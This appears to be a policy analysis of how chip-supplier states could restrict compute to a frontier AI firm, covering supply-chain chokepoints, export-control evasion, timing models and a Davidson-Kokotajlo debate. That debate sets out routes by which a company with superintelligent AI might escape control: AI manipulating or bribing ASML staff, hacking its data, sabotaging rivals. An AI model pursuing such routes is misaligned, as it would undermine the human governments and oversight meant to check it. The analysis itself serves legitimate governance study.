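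For now, this would do OpenAI little harm. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and still depends heavily on Nvidia, because the chip isn't designed for training. But OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install 10 gigawatts of custom chips, more than five times the total capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

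OpenAI is also spreading out its chip manufacturing. Reuters' *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's Korean office on "joint production and research" with Samsung. This would give OpenAI a foundry outside Taiwan, although *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) describes that foundry as running out of capacity. Anthropic is also turning to Samsung and has started a chip design team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Both companies want to depend less on Nvidia, but Taiwan or South Korea can single out any chip they design themselves.

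### A worked example

Suppose the world makes 100 units of new AI chips a year and the target firm uses 10 of them. Two are chips the firm designed itself, and the other eight were designed by Nvidia or a cloud company. All ten are in data centres owned by three American cloud companies, which together buy 50 of the 100 units. These numbers are illustrative, but the firm's one-tenth share is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

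**Fewer lithography machines.** The Dutch government makes ASML ship 10 per cent fewer machines. Because existing machines go on working, chip output would at first fall by much less than that, but suppose that it eventually falls by the full 10 per cent, to 90 units. Price then decides who goes without. Let p be the new price as a multiple of the old one, and suppose that all the other buyers together want 90/p units, while the target firm will pay whatever it must for its 10. The others have to make do with 80 units, so

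p = 90 / 80 = 1.125

The target firm pays 12.5 per cent more but loses no chips, while everyone else loses a ninth of theirs. The firm's share of the world's new chips therefore rises from 10 per cent to 11.1 per cent. This would help the firm outgrow its competitors, which may be what the coalition wanted to prevent.

If the firm cared as much about price as other buyers, it would get nine units instead of ten. Recent behaviour suggests the leading developers care less about price. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. The rent Anthropic agreed to pay for Colossus 1 and its part of Colossus 2 could exceed its total spending on computing power in 2025.

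Taiwan and South Korea could forbid their foundries to make chips that the target firm has designed. The firm would lose two units. The foundries would then sell the freed capacity to Nvidia or another designer, and the firm could rent the extra chips once they were in data centres. Its lasting losses would be the delay, the advantage of a chip suited to its own models, and the cost of the design, which The Next Web's industry sources put at about $500 million.

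The two governments could widen the ban to any chip the firm will use, as BIS did with Huawei in August 2020. They would then need to know which customer a cloud company is buying each Nvidia chip for, and often the cloud company has not decided when it places the order.

**A ban on serving the firm.** No other measure takes as much from the firm and as little from everyone else. The coalition announces that any cloud company that provides the target firm with computing power will receive no more chips. If all three cloud companies obey, the firm loses its ten new units and the older chips it rents from them. Nobody else loses supply, because the ten units become available to other customers.

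The coalition could keep new chips from the firm only by putting pressure on the three American companies that rent chips to it, whose data centres are on American soil. If the coalition threatened to cut off all new chips to just one of them, that company would probably give way rather than lose its supply over one customer. But if all three refused together, the coalition would have to withhold 50% of the world's new AI chips to keep 10% from the firm. It could eventually sell the withheld chips to other buyers, though few of them would have the buildings and electricity ready for so many. Meanwhile, the firm would keep the older chips it already rents from the three companies.

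Washington could make it easier for the companies to refuse by ordering them to keep serving the firm. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of others. Other AI firms are also likely to depend on computing power rented from American companies. Epoch AI calculates that five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

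| Measure | Firm's new units | Everyone else's | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | |
| Chip output 10% lower for lack of machines | 10, at a price 12.5% higher | 80 | ASML |
| Foundry ban on the firm's designs | 8, then up to 10 | 90 at first | TSMC and Samsung |
| Ban on serving the firm, cloud companies obey | 0 | 100 | American cloud companies |
| Ban on serving the firm, cloud companies refuse | 0 | 50 at first | Chip suppliers, by withholding half their output |

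Measures applied closer to the firm in the supply chain target it more precisely, but they increasingly rely on American companies to carry them out. This limits a supplier state's control, because it can only threaten Microsoft or Amazon, whereas it can directly order ASML or TSMC to act.

However, some of those American companies might welcome the threat. Google and SpaceX rent computing power to Anthropic but also compete with it for AI customers, so they have less reason to resist a foreign order to cut it off.

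### How barred buyers have obtained chips anyway

Huawei's experience suggests that a barred firm can still get chips through other companies, which the example assumes it cannot. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a die (a single unpackaged chip) made by TSMC, four years after TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers through Sophgo, a chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and through other Chinese design firms.

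A foundry gets an order and a file describing the chip. Sophgo was a real design company that could plausibly order a large processor. TSMC made the dies for Sophgo, and they ended up in Huawei's products. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the United States put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. By later estimates, Huawei had already received more than two million dies.

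TechInsights could find the die because Huawei sells its processors, so a laboratory can buy one. If an AI firm kept its chips in its own locked data centres, outsiders could not get one to take apart. The firm could also use one of the many young American chip companies as a front, since an order from one would not look suspicious. But a large American company would be taking a legal risk in Taiwan that its suppliers and their managers might not want to share.

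Huawei and SMIC have also used unlisted affiliates. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. Washington had listed one, while the other could import American tools for older kinds of chip. Elsewhere, an unlisted start-up was building its factory across the street from a listed chipmaker. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, and they conclude that officials cannot list companies as fast as Huawei can set them up.

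A company can use chips without importing them by renting them remotely. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was largely legal until BIS's rule of November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from one Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on about 300 rented servers there.

An American AI firm could use an even simpler form of rental. Microsoft and Amazon already run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips, sell the results to their own customers, and share the revenue with the developer. Epoch AI estimates that counting these chips would raise each developer's computing power by roughly a quarter. If a supplier state banned cloud companies from serving the firm, lawyers would argue over whether Microsoft was serving the firm or only using its software. If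 such sales remained legal, the firm could move most of its customers to the cloud companies and use its remaining chips for research.

Cloud companies also rent from one another. SpaceX rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic, and Google rents to Anthropic. SpaceX could therefore cancel its contract with Anthropic and rent more to Google, which could then rent the same amount to Anthropic.

Ordinary smuggling matters less to a firm of this size. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites 2024 reporting on at least eight networks that had smuggled Nvidia chips into China, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. At $30,000 a chip, eight deals of $100 million would buy about 27,000 chips, or about 1.5 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even ten times as many would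 not keep a frontier developer level with its competitors, so a coalition would need to worry mainly about evasion through foundries and cloud companies.

### What sellers check, and how well it works

BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it relies on sellers to check their own customers. In December 2024 it added eight warning signs that exporters must look for and resolve before they ship. These include an order for advanced chipmaking equipment from a factory that supposedly makes older chips, and an order whose final owner or user is unclear.

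After the Sophgo case, BIS gave foundries a stricter rule. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that any processor made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company can check a transistor count far more easily than a foundry can find out who will use a chip. But the rule helps identify AI chips in general, not one firm's chips, so a supplier state that copied it would still have to ask every approved designer, including Nvidia and Broadcom, where its products were going.

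Sellers also have little to gain from looking hard for smuggling. CSIS points out that the chip company still receives its full price in every known smuggling method, so its only financial reason to intervene is the fear of a fine. Even the $1 billion that ZTE paid in 2018 is small beside the Chinese market for AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars a year by 2024. A coalition could change this by threatening to withhold the next shipment of machines or memory from a careless seller.

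The newest tool is location verification. A trusted server sends a random number to a chip, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server in kilometres can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres. Its owner can add delay to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. The limit therefore holds unless someone has extracted the chip's key and is answering from elsewhere. In May 2025, American senators proposed requiring such checks on exported AI chips. That December, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

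Location checks help enforce a ban on a country because they can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in Shenzhen. They are much less useful against an American AI firm that rents chips in Indiana or Texas, because those chips are where the cloud company said they would be. The coalition would need to know whose programs the chips were running, and only the cloud company can tell it that.

Cloud companies know their largest customers. A developer that rents a gigawatt signs contracts years in advance and pays billions of dollars, and its engineers often work with the cloud company's staff. A cloud company could therefore easily tell whether the target firm was a customer, but foreign officials would struggle to get an honest answer from it. They have no right to inspect American data centres. They could refuse chips to any cloud company that would not let auditors in, but an American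 government that opposed the cut-off could forbid the audits.

### How suppliers respond when a customer is named

Even a lawful and well-designed ban leaves suppliers with choices, particularly if it allows some sales under licence. Bai and Li's *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* examines what American companies did after the restrictions on Huawei became strict in 2020. Of 40 companies that had supplied Huawei before 2018, 19 kept supplying it throughout the following years and 21 stopped at some point. Another 12 American companies became suppliers for the first time.

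A supplier with nearly three times as many customers in Huawei's industry as another was about 21 percentage points more likely to leave Huawei. Spending on lobbying made no measurable difference. If an AI firm's suppliers followed the same pattern, TSMC and SK Hynix would give it up readily, because other buyers are waiting for everything they make. A cloud company that had borrowed to build data centres for the firm would keep supplying it as long as the law allowed.

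Most of Huawei's new suppliers had little debt. Their annual operating profit as a share of assets rose by about 4.5 percentage points relative to similar companies that never supplied Huawei. Bai and Li argue that only companies expecting an unusually good deal would take on such a risky customer. They studied just ten new suppliers, so something other than Huawei could explain part of the gain. Still, gaps in a coalition's ban are risky, because a rich customer that others have dropped is attractive to new suppliers. For an American AI firm, these might be Intel, Micron or a packaging company such as Amkor.

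Shares in American companies fell when Washington restricted their customers, but Bai and Li find practically no average effect on the profits of Huawei's suppliers in the years that followed, and no significant loss for those that stopped supplying it. This could reassure supplier states somewhat, although none of those companies had to fear retaliation from a government they depended on.

### Who else gets hurt

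A shortage of lithography machines hurts those who can least afford higher prices. In the example above, other buyers wanted 90 units but get only 80. University laboratories and small AI companies would probably lose more than their share, including those in the supplier states, which rent from the same American cloud providers. Makers of phones and ordinary computers would suffer too, since their processors are made on the same production lines.

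A foundry ban would hurt fewer companies, but they would include some of the firm's partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40 per cent of the Jalapeño chips. If OpenAI takes the rest, a ban on the design would mean Microsoft loses two chips for every three OpenAI loses. The ban would also miss model training, the work foreign governments are most likely to fear, because OpenAI trains its models on other chips and uses Jalapeño to serve users.

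If Taiwan banned TPUs to reach Anthropic, it would do far more harm, because it would also disrupt Google, which rents computing power to Anthropic. TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power, and about half of the computing power Google devotes to machine learning goes to its cloud business, whose customers include hospitals, banks and governments.

If cloud companies dropped the target firm, the main bystanders affected would be the people who use its models. OpenAI has around one billion users. In 2025 it split its computing power roughly evenly between serving them and research, according to Epoch AI. If a firm with that split lost a third of its computing power, it could keep all its research going by cutting the computing power it uses to serve users by two-thirds. The firm would choose which users to drop and could start with those in the countries that had imposed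 the ban.

Cloud companies and their lenders would lose as well. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to pay for computing power for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If a partial cut-off made its service worse and customers left, Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies for the capacity they had already built. If it could not pay, they would have to find new tenants for data centres they had designed for Anthropic.

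## How long a cut-off takes to hurt, and whether the firm could work around it

A ban on selling finished chips to an AI firm would leave it short of chips within weeks, but a ban on new lithography machines might take two years to make much difference. In general, the earlier in the supply chain a state's input comes, the longer the firm can carry on without it. The Netherlands, which has the most complete monopoly of any supplier state, would therefore wait longest for a ban to affect the firm.

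### New machines and installed ones

Installed machines would outlast almost any export ban. ASML writes in *Refurbished systems* that it measures a machine's life in decades and that customers still use almost every system it has sold.

ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. With about 65 more in 2026 and 85 in 2027, chipmakers would have about 450 by the end of 2027. If the Dutch government stopped all deliveries from January 2027, chipmakers would have about 365, or 19 per cent fewer. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* reports that ASML planned to raise its capacity to 110 EUV machines a year by 2028. If the ban lasted through 2028, chipmakers would have about 365 machines instead of 560, or 35 per cent fewer.

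Chip output would drop later than these figures suggest. A chipmaker needs several months to install and test an EUV machine, and a wafer can then take up to six months to become finished chips. If a machine due in January 2027 didn't arrive, the chips it would have made would be missing from around the start of 2028. Even then, a firm willing to outbid other buyers might not lose any chips.

A ban on one chipmaker could do harm long after the government lifted it. ASML's order book for 2027 and 2028 is nearly full, and the company is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030. A customer that lost its place might wait years for another, which could matter to AI developers that want their own factories. KSL mentions TeraFab, Elon Musk's proposed chip factory, as a possible large buyer of ASML's machines. Musk's company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, so a Dutch minister who wanted to restrain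 that developer could start by refusing export licences for TeraFab.

### Servicing, spare parts and remote shut-off

*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* does not settle how much upkeep the installed machines need from ASML. The amount depends on the type of machine. According to ChinaTalk's *Lithography*, immersion DUV machines can run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part.

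EUV machines need more maintenance. For example, tin from the droplets settles on the mirror that gathers the light, and technicians have to clean or replace the mirror. Evertiq's *ASML* says the machines need many technicians and would stop working without them. A complete loss of service would probably start to reduce EUV output within weeks or months, though nobody has tried withholding service from a leading foundry.

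ASML's *Customer support* says the company has about 10,000 customer support staff and that a stopped machine costs thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, one idle day would cost the owner about €2.9 million. Many of the support staff work near customers' plants, where ASML also keeps spare parts. The Dutch government would therefore have to forbid technical help as well as new shipments, and the parts already in Taiwan would still delay the harm.

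IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a proposed US law that would forbid ASML to sell chip machines to Chinese customers or maintain the ones they have, which could cost the company as much as $9 billion in sales. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein argues in *Lithography War* (2026) that this would backfire. About 350 of ASML's immersion machines are running in China. If ASML withdrew, Chinese companies could service the machines, copy their parts and collect the data they generate. ASML uses this data to improve its designs, and even the factories that own the machines cannot see it.

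The engineer is campaigning against the bill, and nobody can test the prediction in advance. But a Dutch ban on servicing machines at plants in Arizona would carry a similar risk, because technicians there would have a strong reason to learn to run the machines without ASML, and Washington could order ASML's American subsidiaries to help them.

ASML may also be able to turn the machines off. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML can remotely shut down an EUV machine. The Taipei Times (2024), which carried the story, said ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Evertiq, also citing Bloomberg, reported that ASML had told the Dutch government about this ability. The officials were worried about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which case the aim would be to stop every machine.

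A remote shut-off would be far too blunt to use against one AI firm. TSMC could also disconnect its machines from ASML if it expected an order to shut them off, though it would then lose remote diagnosis and updates. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that its factories could not operate without real-time contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

### Wafers, memory and finished chips

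Taiwan can choose how quickly a foundry ban hurts the firm. If it bars TSMC from accepting new orders from the firm, wafers already in production will still supply chips for three to six months. If it bans exports, finished chips stay in Taiwan and the firm runs short within weeks. To switch to Samsung or Intel, the firm would probably need a year or more to adapt its design and test the result, even if the new foundry had spare capacity.

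High-bandwidth memory also takes a long time to make. The research firm TrendForce estimated in 2024 that a stack takes more than six months from the start of the wafer. But South Korea could stop exports of finished stacks as well as new production, which would leave packaging plants with only the stacks they already had. A Japanese cut-off of photoresist could hurt almost as quickly, because photoresist typically keeps for less than a year and so foundries cannot store a large reserve.

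Finished processors keep well in storage, so a firm with enough warning would stockpile them, as Huawei did. It would struggle to find many spare chips in late 2026, when its competitors want them too. But delivered chips often sit unused until the buildings and electricity for them are ready, so the firm's computing power could keep growing for some months after its last shipment.

The table gives rough estimates for a ban imposed without warning.

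| What the states withhold | Time until the first shortage | What delays the harm |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | About a year, with small losses at first | Installed machines |
| Service and parts for EUV machines | Weeks to months | Local technicians and spare parts |
| Service and parts for immersion DUV machines | Many months | The machines' reliability |
| Photoresist | A few months | Stocks at foundries |
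| New foundry orders | Three to six months | Wafers already in production |
| High-bandwidth memory | One to six months | Stocks at packaging plants |
| Finished chips | Weeks | Stockpiles and chips awaiting installation |

None of these measures takes away the computing power the firm already owns or rents.

### How fast the firm would fall behind

Suppose the firm has as much computing power as all its rivals together when the cut-off begins. The firm's then stays fixed, while the rivals' multiplies by g every year. After t years the firm's share of the total is

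share = 1 / (1 + gᵗ)

If the rivals' computing power doubles each year, g is 2, and the firm's share falls from a half to a third after one year and a fifth after two. Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI cites forecasts in which OpenAI goes from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 5 or 6 a year later, which implies a factor of about 2.6 to 3.2. If g is 3, the firm's share falls to a quarter after one year and a tenth after two.

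The firm would also lose some chips to breakdowns. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty HBM 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 per cent of its chips a year. Some of the chips surely worked again after a restart or repair, so the true loss was probably lower. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, which also suggests they don't expect most chips to fail soon.

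Even a 9 per cent annual loss would matter much less than the rivals' growth. It would make the firm's share after two years about 8 per cent instead of 10.

Better algorithms complicate the calculation, because they let a developer get the same result from fewer chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Their data ended in 2023, before AI did much of the research, so the gain may now be larger. Researchers call the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms "effective computing power".

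The next table assumes that the rivals' algorithms improve threefold a year, and that the firm's do too, except in the last row. In the third row, the firm has a six-month lead in algorithms when the cut-off begins, which is worth a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

| Assumption | Firm's share at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' chips double yearly | 50% | 33% | 20% |
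| Rivals' chips triple yearly | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Rivals' chips triple; firm starts six months ahead in algorithms | 63% | 37% | 16% |
| Rivals' chips triple; firm's algorithms improve ninefold a year | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A six-month lead in algorithms would hold rivals off for only six months, because their chips and the algorithms both improve threefold a year. To stay level for longer, the firm would need its algorithms to improve ninefold a year, three times as much as its rivals'. It could do this if AI doubled the speed of its research and nobody else's, since it would then make two years' progress (3 × 3) in one. But its researchers would have only a fixed number of chips for their experiments, and rivals could copy some of their discoveries.

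The firm could also move chips from serving customers to research. A developer that splits its computing power evenly between the two could double the research share once. With its rivals' computing power tripling each year, that would offset about seven and a half months of their growth, and the developer would lose most of its income from users.

A firm cut off from new chips could still train better models even as it fell behind its rivals. If its stock of chips stayed the same and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years it could train a model that would have needed nine times its computing power at the start. A coalition that fears the firm's dominance might be satisfied if it fell behind. But a freeze on new chips would only delay a particular dangerous model, so a coalition that fears one would have to prevent the firm from ever training it.

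### Whether the harm would come in time

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast could easily be wrong by a year or more. But if it is roughly right, a Dutch ban on new EUV machines that began in January 2027 would start to reduce the supply of chips only after the AI it was meant to prevent had arrived.

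A ban on finished chips in January 2027 would leave the firm with a quarter of the total by December, instead of a half. Whether that would stop it from automating its research depends on how many chips the final steps require, which outsiders don't know. If the firm already had enough, the ban would mainly limit how many AI researchers it could run and how many experiments they could do.

How close the firm's rivals are matters as much as the date. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, beat the previous record by 5 points, equal to about four months of progress at that average rate. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that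 the best model anyone can download is about three months behind the best public models from closed companies.

Those comparisons leave out what companies keep private, so a firm with a much better internal model could be further ahead than its products suggest. On the public evidence, though, a frontier firm would lose its lead within months of losing its supply of new chips. A cut-off could therefore hurt it badly, but foreign states would have less reason to impose one, because several rivals would be about to build the same thing. States would have more reason to cut off a firm that was far ahead, but that firm could survive a cut-off for longer.

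### Davidson's argument that one company could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how a firm might pull ahead permanently, though its main argument is about countries. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, an economy can spend its output on making more of them, which produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up. The economy that starts out largest then grows fastest, and its share of world output rises towards 100 per cent. Trade weakens this argument because other countries can form a larger bloc. The argument is also weaker because technology is usually easier to copy than to invent.

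Davidson thinks a company could keep its discoveries to itself more easily than a country could, because it has a single management and can refuse any sale that would help others catch up. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then using its better algorithms or more impressive demonstrations to raise money and buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then control almost all of the world's high-quality mental work.

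But the company would also need factories, machines and robots, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough. Davidson therefore asks how fast the company's capital would have to copy itself. He generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to

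$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The company needs about 8.6 doublings to reach $400 trillion. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work was one doubling a year. At that rate, the company would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, and would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

He later edited the essay to say that he had used the wrong starting point. AI might improve its own software very quickly without new chips, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, and the company would then begin its nine months with much more capable AI. That AI might design machines that copy themselves faster. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that the most plausible version involved a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time of about a month and falling.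 At a steady monthly rate, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months, so the argument depends on the doubling time getting shorter. He said he would still bet against the company.

An early cut-off could stop the company from buying up the chips that would secure its monopoly. A later one could slow the copying of physical capital, because robots and automated factories need processors. Suppose the company's capital could not double until it found a new source of chips, and that this took six of its nine months. It would then have time for three doublings and would end with $8 trillion, or 2 per cent of everyone else's capital. The company might avoid most of that delay if simple robots could run on older chips, which many more factories can make.

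The essay's answer to dependence on foreign suppliers works less well for a company. Davidson imagines that the United States suddenly stops trading and every country's output falls to a third, which leaves America with the same share of world output as before. But under a ban on one named firm, only that firm loses its suppliers, and its share falls because everyone else can go on trading.

But if a software explosion had already begun, a freeze on new chips might come too late. In the same discussion, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a fast explosion would give about a millionfold advantage in effective computing power. Rivals whose chips tripled every year would need more than twelve years to close that gap with hardware alone, so they would have to catch up by making the same discoveries six months later. Davidson expects the explosion to end eventually, as the easy improvements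 are used up, and the number of chips each side has would then matter again.

### The dispute over ASML

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks a company could outgrow the world more easily than Davidson thinks it could. Much of their disagreement in the discussion of the essay was about whether ASML could hold up a company with superintelligent AI.

Davidson expected the company to grow faster if it worked with existing manufacturers, which have knowledge and machines it lacks. Those manufacturers could ask for a large share of the profits. He argued that ASML would be in an especially strong position because it has no competitor and could wait six months to make a deal with the second-best AI company instead.

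Kokotajlo replied that the leading company would find a way around ASML. The company could buy ASML in a hostile takeover, or it could offer ASML's suppliers huge sums to switch to supplying it, then build its own machines in less than six months. It could hack ASML to steal its data. Its AI might also manipulate or bribe ASML's staff and directors. He regarded ASML as close to the best example of a monopoly that could resist an AI company, and thought most other manufacturers would be easier to play against one another.

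Buying ASML would answer Davidson's point about profits, since the AI company would own both sides of the bargain. But ASML is Europe's most valuable company, so a takeover would be expensive. A Dutch foundation also holds an option on new shares that it could use to block a hostile bidder, and the Dutch government can review foreign takeovers in the chip industry before they happen. More importantly for supplier states, an American-owned ASML would still need Dutch export licences, just as Skydio's Japanese-owned battery supplier had to obey Beijing.

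Kokotajlo and Davidson were discussing a manufacturer that wanted a good price, but a supplier state that wants the AI firm to change its conduct may refuse any price. Bribing ASML's directors would not get the firm an export licence.

**Poaching ASML's suppliers.** This plan has some basis, because ASML buys most of what goes into its machines. *Key Takeaways for Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of its EUV tools in-house. The newsletter writer Winston counts 5,100 ASML suppliers, but only one qualified supplier for each of the hardest parts.

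Davidson replied that ASML had built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output. A newcomer could not buy that much in one year, even if it used the parts far more efficiently, so he expected many months of delay. This answers Kokotajlo's claim about speed more than his claim that the plan would eventually work. Neither considered a ban that also covered the suppliers. If Berlin joined the coalition, money alone would not get the firm Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's lasers. The firm could still get access to the parts of the supply chain in San Diego and Connecticut, especially with Washington's help.

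Davidson doubted that hacking companies like ASML to steal their knowledge would work. They already protect themselves by keeping important data on computers without an internet connection, and their engineers carry some of the knowledge in their heads.

Recent attempts to copy EUV machines mostly support him. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China, which ASML denied. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a new owner would learn less from even a complete machine than people fear. Studying it could speed up work on particular components and reveal some design choices, but would not supply the experience of making thousands of processes work together, the supplier relationships or the ability to keep the machine running. The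 Chinese laboratory behind the EUV prototype reported in December 2025 had former ASML engineers and could study older machines, yet Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* describes the prototype as unfit for manufacturing.

But those were human engineers, and Kokotajlo's argument is about AI far better than any of them. Such an AI might work out in weeks what took ASML years of trial and error, especially if it had good records of the trials. If @lithos_graphein is right that ASML's machines produce a stream of data that drives each improvement, then some of the knowledge Davidson says is in people's heads is also in files, and a thief would rather have those files than one of the machines.

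Better thinking would shorten the physical work less. Someone has to polish and coat the mirrors, assemble the machine, install it in a clean factory and run wafers through hundreds of steps. Kokotajlo's six months cover only the time to a working machine. At today's speed, the first chips could take up to six more months, and one machine would make only a small fraction of the chips a frontier firm uses.

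Whether that year of delay hurts the firm depends on what the coalition withholds. If the Dutch government withheld only new EUV machines, the firm could keep buying chips from existing factories and might finish its own machines before the shortage became serious. If Taiwan and South Korea also withheld chips, the firm's share of computing power would fall from a half to a quarter by the time its first replacement chips arrived.

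Kokotajlo also put the chance of superintelligent AI designing and building microscopic machines within three months, by running experiments in laboratories around the world, at between 5 and 50 per cent. The company could then make what it needed without lithography, and so without ASML. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent. Export controls on chips could do little to prevent this, though governments might notice one company renting thousands of laboratories.

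Of Kokotajlo's arguments, Davidson found the one about other AI companies strongest. ASML can refuse to sell to the leader because a competitor will soon have AI that is nearly as good, and ASML can sell to that company instead. If the leader held its rivals back for years, through sabotage or by persuading the government to merge them into one project, ASML would give up a great deal by waiting. Similarly, a supplier state's hospitals, banks and factories could in December 2026 replace one American firm's models with another's within months, but they would lose that choice if the leading firm had no close rival left.

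## What supplier states have done with their leverage so far

Since 2019, three of the four supplier states have restricted chips or chipmaking inputs during a dispute. Japan tightened controls on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and Taiwan announced limits on chips for South Africa. The Netherlands has blocked sales of some ASML machines to Chinese customers, and in 2025 it took control of a Chinese-owned chipmaker. The Dutch have also bargained with Washington for four years over ASML's trade with China, which is the nearest thing to a test of how much leverage a lithography monopoly gives a state over the United States.

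### Bargaining over ASML's sales to China

The Dutch government first withheld a machine from a particular company in 2019, when American officials lobbied it until it let ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC lapse. SMIC had ordered the machine in 2018. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

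In October 2022 the US government restricted 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to adopt similar controls. It particularly wanted the Dutch to stop selling China immersion DUV machines, which Chinese chipmakers were using in place of EUV. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too."

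Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments to find out whether that need gave the Dutch any influence. *Challenges to Chokepoints* previews a longer paper based on those interviews. Dylan picked ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that if the Dutch government gained no leverage even from ASML, states with weaker chokepoints should expect none. Leverage here means the ability to change or constrain a leading power's decisions through the risk that whoever holds the chokepoint will use it. Dylan coded the answers, for example by counting the reasons officials gave for not using America's strongest legal tool sooner.

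The two governments set their thresholds by overlay error, which is how far a machine misaligns a new layer of circuitry with the one below.

- In January 2023 President Biden raised the machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch.
- In June 2023 the Dutch introduced licences for immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's best models.
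- In October 2023 the United States claimed control over machines with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese plants. The claim applied however little American content a machine had.
- In September 2024 the Dutch began to license those machines themselves, and the American claim no longer applied to them.
- In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

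Dutch leverage seems to partly explain why Washington restricted its own toolmakers first. The restrictions hurt those companies, Lam Research most of all. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, publicly called them a down payment, after allies had told him the United States should have "skin in the game". The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV.

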